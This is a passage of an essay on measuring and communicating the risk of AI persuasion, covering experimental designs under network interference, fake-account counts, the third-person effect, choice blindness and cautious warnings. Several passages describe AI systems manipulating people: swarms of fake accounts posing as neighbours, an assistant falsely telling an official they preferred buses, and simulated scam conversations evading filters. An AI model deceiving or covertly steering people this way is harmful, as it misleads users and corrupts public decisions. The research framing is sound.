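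An invented example shows how much an experiment can miss. Suppose a chatbot moves each resident who uses it two points against a city's tram. If everybody used it, residents' influence on each other would add three more points. The total effect, meaning the difference between everyone in the city using the chatbot and nobody using it, would be five points.

Suppose researchers give the AI to a random half of the residents. Half of everyone's contacts then use it, and conversations with them move both groups by 1.5 points. Users end up 3.5 points more opposed and the control group 1.5 points more opposed. The difference between the groups is two points, which leaves out the three points that other people's influence would add if everyone used the AI.

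Researchers can do better by giving the chatbot to everyone in half of the communities and nobody in the rest. If residents have 80 per cent of their contacts in their own community and the others are spread evenly, the results look like this:

| Who gets the chatbot | Change in treatment group | Change in control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random half of residents | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
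| Everyone in a random half of communities | 4.7 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Everyone in one city, nobody in another | 5.0 | 0 | 5.0 |

Randomly assigning individuals is least reliable in the settings where many agents have the most influence, because people there also influence each other. If researchers hid the posts of a swarm of AI agents from a random half of a forum, those members would still read replies from the other half and notice the change in mood. The two halves might end up with the same opinions, and the researchers would find no effect even if the swarm had changed opinions across the whole forum.

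Interference can also make an effect look too large. If the chatbot's users campaigned so aggressively that they pushed everyone 1.5 points back towards the tram, the individual experiment would still measure an effect of two points, although the total effect would be only half a point.

Assigning whole communities to treatment or control works best when the communities are well separated, according to *Inspection-Guided Randomization* (2024). That is a reasonable assumption for distant villages but a poor one for online forums, whose members may belong to many others. To test for interference, researchers can assign individuals in one part of an experiment and whole communities in another. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes this design, in which a clear difference between the two estimates suggests interference.

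Researchers can also use the two estimates to calculate the total effect. In the example, the estimates differ by 2.4 points. If researchers know that 80 per cent of contacts are inside the community, the full influence of other people is 2.4 / 0.8 = 3 points. Adding the direct effect of 2 points gives a total of 5. *Causal Inference under Network Interference Using a Mixture of Randomized Experiments* (2023) develops a similar but more general method. The calculation assumes that influence grows in proportion to the share of contacts who are exposed, which may not be true.

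In the naming game that Centola and colleagues ran, a committed minority had little effect until it reached about a quarter of the group. An experiment that exposed only 10 or 20 per cent of people would have missed the change. *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments* (2024) describes a two-stage design that can find such thresholds. Researchers randomly assign each community a level of exposure, such as 0, 25, 50 or 75 per cent, then randomly choose whom to expose within it. Comparing exposed and unexposed people in one community gives the direct effect at that level, and comparing unexposed people across communities shows how much the effect spread to them.

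The experiment is hard to run because it needs many communities. If each of the four levels needs 430 to detect a one-point difference, the total is about 1,700 communities and 1.7 million people.

### What a count of fake accounts leaves out

Platforms can count a swarm's accounts more easily than they can measure its effect. A post affects someone only if the platform shows it to them, they read it and it changes what they think. Olejnik and colleagues record these steps separately in their simulation. Outsiders can rarely do this on a real platform, because companies restrict access to the data and a campaign may span several sites.

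*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* reports that widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content. An account whose posts are quoted in a newspaper therefore matters more than a thousand accounts with no readers.

A measured effect is hard to interpret when researchers don't know how many people the message reached. *Blameocracy* (2025) estimates how political rhetoric that assigns blame affects donations. Its data imply that the rhetoric persuaded 0.94 per cent of the people it reached if it reached everyone it could have, and about 9.45 per cent if it reached only a tenth of them.

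The number of fake accounts a platform reports depends on how good its detectors are. If it finds 20 per cent of 1,000 fake accounts one year and 50 per cent of 600 the next, its published total rises from 200 to 300 even though the real number has fallen by 400.

Investigators could estimate the number of fake accounts the way ecologists estimate animal populations, by taking two samples and counting the overlap. If one team finds 60 fake accounts, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. But this works only if being on one list doesn't make an account more likely to be on the other. If both teams look for repeated wording, they will find the same careless accounts, and both could miss a thousand careful ones without the estimate changing.

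Undetected accounts also distort estimates of the effect. Suppose a swarm moves its readers by five points, and researchers compare people who saw the swarm's known accounts with people who apparently saw none of its accounts. If 40 per cent of the second group in fact saw undetected accounts, that group has moved by two points on average, so the measured effect is only three points.

The distortion is even worse if researchers judge public opinion from posts. On a forum with 3,000 real members, 40 per cent of whom oppose the tram, a swarm of 1,000 undetected fake opponents would raise apparent opposition to 55 per cent without persuading anyone, and the increase would look like a change in members' opinions.

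### A measurement programme

For a single persuader, the most useful experiment would begin when a voter replies to a campaign's text. Software would then randomly assign the person to a persuasive chatbot or one that only explains how to vote. This avoids diluting the effect with the 98 or 99 per cent of people who never reply. If a campaign instead texted a random half of voters and persuaded 20 per cent of the 1.7 per cent who replied, researchers would need nearly 700,000 voters to detect the effect. Assigning people after they reply would require only about 200 repliers, whom a campaign could find by texting around 12,000 voters.

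The effect outside a paid survey may be much smaller than 20 points. Just over 10,000 people replied to the texts in the Wisconsin campaign. If half of them had talked to the neutral chatbot and everyone had answered a survey afterwards, the smallest difference researchers could have detected would have been about three points, or about six if only one in five had answered. The campaign would also have given up thousands of chances to persuade someone, so an outside funder might have to pay for them.

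Researchers should continue laboratory tests, repeating the same topics every six months and keeping one old model in every round as a fixed reference. They could then tell whether newer models had become more persuasive or people had become harder to persuade. In each round, they should record a real action as well as an attitude, and contact participants again after one month and six months.

Measuring the effect of a swarm requires experiments on groups. Researchers could build private forums and recruit volunteers who know that some members may be fake, but not which ones. Each forum would have 30 real people, and agents would write 0, 10, 25 or 40 per cent of the posts. The arguments and the total number of posts would stay the same, so that only the apparent agreement varied. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.05 between members of the same forum, detecting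 a five-point difference would take about 32 forums at each level, or about 3,800 people in total. Several experiments on single chatbots have used more people than that. Warned volunteers would probably be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the experiment might underestimate the effect.

Platforms could supply the field evidence, because many of them constantly run randomized tests of how they rank posts. After discovering a swarm, a platform could compare the later behaviour of users who had seen more or fewer of the swarm's posts only because of those tests. This would expose nobody to additional deception. To estimate how many swarm accounts it misses, the platform could have a separate team create test accounts in a closed copy of the site and measure what share its detectors find. The accuracy of that estimate would depend on how closely the test accounts imitated a real swarm.

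When many agents interact, there is no single campaign for researchers to switch off, and few people are untouched by AI writing, so researchers would have to compare groups exposed to different mixtures of AI. They could start with monthly checks for slants that the main assistants share, but these would not measure the effect on people. To measure that, researchers could work with towns that are about to introduce AI assistants in schools and public offices, and randomly decide which towns start first and whether each uses one model or several. They would survey residents before and after, including people who never use the assistants, because a change among non-users would show that the influence had spread.

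Few towns are likely to agree to this, and the comparison between early and late starters ends once they all have the assistants. With 50 towns in each group, 1,000 residents surveyed in each town and the same correlation of 0.01, researchers could detect a shift as small as about three percentage points on a yes-or-no question. To detect a smaller shift, they would have to pool results from several countries, as Coppock and colleagues did with advertising experiments.

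## Why the risk is hard to communicate

Until researchers run more of these experiments, anyone warning people about AI influence has to rely heavily on examples and analogies, which are both awkward for this subject.

A speaker might try to explain the risk by describing how an AI could get a tram line cancelled. If the AI sends an official a list of cost overruns, the audience will think of an ordinary lobbyist. If it types two sentences and the official obeys, they will think of a stage hypnotist. A better story would need a method that works better than the lobbyist's and that no human has thought of. But a speaker who could describe the method would have thought of it, so nobody can demonstrate a technique beyond human skill until an AI has used it.

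Some of an AI persuader's advantages are easy to explain. The AI that beat champion debaters made about 37 factual claims per conversation, which is faster than a human can type. Linch also counts changing what people expect others to do as a form of persuasion. A general who believes that all the other generals support a coup may join it without hearing any argument for it, and if every general believes this, it becomes true. These examples are believable, but they sound like things people already do.

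### What chess can and cannot explain

A beginner playing a top chess program can be sure of losing without foreseeing any of its moves. Similarly, people could expect a superhuman persuader to succeed without knowing what it would say.

The analogy is right that failing to imagine a method is poor evidence that none exists. But confidence about chess comes from a long record of games, which players summarise in ratings. If one player's rating is *D* points higher, their expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

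1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 0.91. Persuaders have no such rating. The closest equivalent is the contests with debaters and canvassers, which cover only short text conversations between strangers.

Chess also has fixed rules, and a player has to move even when every move makes things worse. The official can ask a colleague, postpone the decision or close the laptop. Nearly everyone who received a campaign's text in 2026 didn't answer. But chess players know they have an opponent, while an official who sees the assistant as a helper has no reason to defend against it. In that respect, persuasion may be easier than chess. The analogy therefore supports the claim that a strong persuader's methods could surprise us, but not that the persuader would nearly always win.

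### Why listeners think of someone else

Listeners may accept an example and still assume it applies only to other people. The sociologist W. Phillips Davison named this the third-person effect in *The Third-Person Effect in Communication* (1983). In four informal surveys, Davison asked groups of 25 to 35 people how much things like campaign messages and television advertising influenced them and other people. On average, they thought the influence on others was greater.

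*The Third Person Effect*, a blog post on Davison's article, quotes an older example. In two American surveys from 1945, nearly four in five people said that the mass killings of Jews in Europe had not changed their own attitudes towards Jews in the United States. But in one of the surveys, over half expected other people's attitudes to change.

Later research confirmed the pattern. *Discrepancy between Perceived First-Person and Perceived Third-Person Mass Media Effects* describes surveys in two Midwestern cities in which almost 90 per cent of people judged that the mass media influenced them less than they influenced other people. Sun, Pan and Shen (2008), in *Understanding the third-person perception*, combined 106 studies and found that the effect depended on whether the influence seemed desirable, but not on how researchers had run the studies. Meirick, for example, found that undergraduates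 expected cigarette advertisements to affect other people more, but anti-smoking messages to affect themselves more. Few people would want to be manipulated by a chatbot, so the effect is probably strong for AI manipulation.

These answers don't show which part of the comparison is wrong. If a tenth of people were extremely easy to influence, the other nine-tenths could all be less easily influenced than average, although no more than half can be below the median. Davison asked whether people overestimate the effect on others or underestimate the effect on themselves. *Behind the third-person effect* suggests that people assume more exposure means more influence on others, but take more conditions into account when judging themselves.

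An audience could therefore agree that AI manipulation is a serious danger but take no precautions of its own. Some may prefer to restrict what others see. People who show a stronger third-person effect are more willing to censor pornography and violent television, though researchers have not found the same for news and political coverage.

### Defending a choice one never made

People also tend to believe they would notice if somebody interfered with their opinions. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of this belief. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants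 noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and at most 26 per cent counting later reports. They explained choices they had not made in as much detail, and with as much confidence, as choices they had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested whether people notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements, then used a hidden paper slip to reverse two of them. Someone who had agreed with forbidding mass surveillance of email now appeared to have agreed with permitting it. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one reversal, and many argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said. People missed almost a third of the reversals even when they had chosen the most extreme rating.

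Three later studies altered other kinds of answer:

- Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, changed political opinions before Argentina's 2015 presidential election.
- Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, made people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump look more moderate than they were.
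- Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had people compare two AI answers, as companies do when training chatbots, and then showed them the one they had rejected as if they had chosen it.

| What the researchers altered | People who saw altered choices | Changes they noticed or corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of face | 120 | 13% at the time, at most 26% in all |
| Moral opinions | 160 | 44–50% |
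| Political opinions in Argentina, face to face | 56 | 40% |
| Political opinions in Argentina, online | 2,472 | 45% |
| Ratings of Clinton and Trump, on paper | 69 | 12% |
| Choice between AI answers | 50 | 9% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable because the alterations differed in size. For example, the American ratings were moved towards the middle, while the moral opinions were reversed.

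It is less clear whether false feedback changes what people later think or do. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found that attitudes shifted towards the altered answers and remained shifted a week later. A Swedish experiment also changed voting intentions. In Argentina, however, nobody in the face-to-face study changed their vote after seeing a false summary of their views. Online, 5 per cent did, compared with 3.9 per cent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The American participants defended the moderate answers attributed to them but rated the candidates' competence no differently from the control group.

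*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) challenges the idea that people don't notice the swaps. Its 64 participants chose between pictures while a camera measured their pupils, which widen with surprise. Their pupils widened when they saw a swapped picture, whether or not they reported the swap, and participants often said afterwards that they had noticed a swap and kept quiet. Politeness or indifference may therefore explain many of the earlier results. But the people who defended reversed moral opinions seemed genuinely surprised when the experimenters showed them the trick. Bortolotti and Sullivan-Bissett (2019), in *Is choice blindness a case of self-ignorance?*, consider another possibility, that people have changed their choice rather than being wrong about it.

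In these experiments, the researchers misled participants about their own earlier answers, so the results don't show that a chatbot can argue people into new beliefs. The closest AI equivalent would be an assistant that falsely tells the official they had expressed a preference for buses. Even an official who noticed might let it pass, and the false preference would then go into the briefing paper. The experiments do give a reason to doubt anyone who says "I would know", since people can give confident reasons for a choice they never made. But speakers need to use this point carefully, because it could cast doubt on any opinion, including their own.

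### Influence without a culprit

A single persuader can be blamed for manipulation, and investigators might be able to name the operator of a swarm. An ecology of agents has no such culprit. If many assistants describe a city's tram mainly in terms of cost, residents may gradually stop caring about journey times, even if every sentence the assistants write is accurate. A journalist who asks who caused the change, what they said and when will find only averages across many conversations.

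Readers of Kulveit's post about the Xhosa had trouble picturing the risk. When one asked for concrete examples, another described a future in which people copy their minds into computers. The copies of dead relatives would think a thousand times faster than the living and manipulate them into handing over resources. Someone else then asked what a good outcome would look like if that was the bad one.

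Kulveit's own examples were shorter, but they also led the discussion away from manipulation, to the best use of a star. The reader who had asked for them imagined Amy, who leaves her wealth to a digital copy that gradually turns into something she would have hated. The reader agreed that this was a waste, but thought it mattered far less than whether other people used their stars to support one happy planet or a hundred. These few comments come from people who already read about AI out of interest, so they are weak evidence about the public, who may find the subject even harder.

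Kulveit suggests that people find a harmful culture harder to recognise than a harmful economy or state because culture is part of who they are. He also expects the loss of human influence to feel fine, since the culture would explain why the loss was good. That could be true, but it makes the warning difficult to test, because if contentment is a symptom, reports of contentment can't count as evidence against the warning. Anyone giving the warning would need some other sign, such as people spending more on spreading an idea while their health or income gets worse.

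### What a warning can damage

People are tempted to exaggerate a risk when the accurate account is dull. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, claimed that it could target voters by personality. The firm did misuse data, but critics who repeated its claims about its powers were repeating its sales pitch. Simon notes that people have worried about personalised messages ever since, although personalisation had little effect in the AI experiments.

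A warning can also make people act on influence that never happened. Davison became interested in the subject after learning about Japanese leaflets that urged black American soldiers at Iwo Jima to desert. There was no sign that the leaflets had worked, but the army withdrew the unit the next day. Similarly, an official who hears that a swarm has turned residents against the tram might shelve it, even if the residents never changed their minds.

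Real people can suffer too if everyone starts looking for bots. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 accounts on a forum are fake, and users accuse 80 per cent of the fake accounts but also 20 per cent of the real ones. They would accuse 40 fake accounts and 190 real people, so more than four in five of the accused would be innocent. Schroeder and colleagues expect that users who can't tell who is real may fall back on follower counts, verification badges and fame. Celebrities would then gain influence at the expense of ordinary people, though reliable news organisations might gain influence too.

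Detailed warnings can also give manipulators ideas. When Gressel's team reported that three content filters had missed every one of its simulated scam conversations, it alerted both the companies and scammers to a weakness. But withholding details makes a warning harder to assess. Yudkowsky never released the transcripts of his AI-box experiments, so sceptics cannot judge what persuaded the gatekeepers.

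### Whether the alarm is misleading

Some researchers think that fear of manipulation is a misunderstanding. In *People believe misinformation is a threat because they assume others are gullible*, Altay and Acerbi (2024) studied 600 people in Britain and 601 in the United States. People who thought others were easier to fool than themselves tended to see online misinformation as more dangerous. Worried people were also more willing to like and share alarmist stories about misinformation. In DW Akademie's *Disinformation*, Altay compares such fears to earlier moral panics about new technology. Researchers who share this view point out that unreliable news is a tiny part of what people read, most people don't share it, and people on average find false news less plausible than true news.

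This is a good objection to the assumption that the public believes whatever it sees. But why people hold a fear doesn't determine whether it is justified. The AI experiments measured how far participants' own attitudes moved, so their results don't depend on guesses about how gullible other people are. Much of what the chatbots told people was accurate, so data on how rarely people read false news is of little use for judging one-sided conversations full of true claims. The objection is stronger against claims that AI is already deciding elections, for which there is no good evidence.

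Linch shows that someone can worry about AI persuasion and still present the evidence on the other side. Linch ranks persuasion among the most important AI abilities to worry about, but concedes that laboratory results have mostly not affected the real world. Industries that depend on persuasion have also adopted language models at a rate typical of office work, far more slowly than software engineering has. Linch now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can fully automate AI research.

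### What a sound warning would state

The claim "AI can brainwash voters" leaves out almost everything a listener would need to check it. A sound warning would specify who is influenced, how, by how much, and compared with what. The table gives an example for each type of influence.

| | Single persuader | Swarm | Ecology of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Paid volunteers discussing British policy | An official who reads local forums | Residents who ask various assistants about the tram |
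| Route | One text conversation, typically 14 minutes long | A thousand accounts that pass for neighbours | Answers that all concentrate on cost |
| How much | About 13 points out of 100 at first, and about 2 after five to ten months | Unknown | Unknown |
| Compared with what | A chat about a neutral topic | The same forum without the fake accounts | Assistants whose slants are independent |

A speaker can admit that an effect is unknown and still give useful advice. For example, they could tell the official that some of the complaints about the tram may come from fake accounts, that nobody knows how much such accounts change opinions, and that it would be worth calling a few residents along the route before deciding what the city wants.
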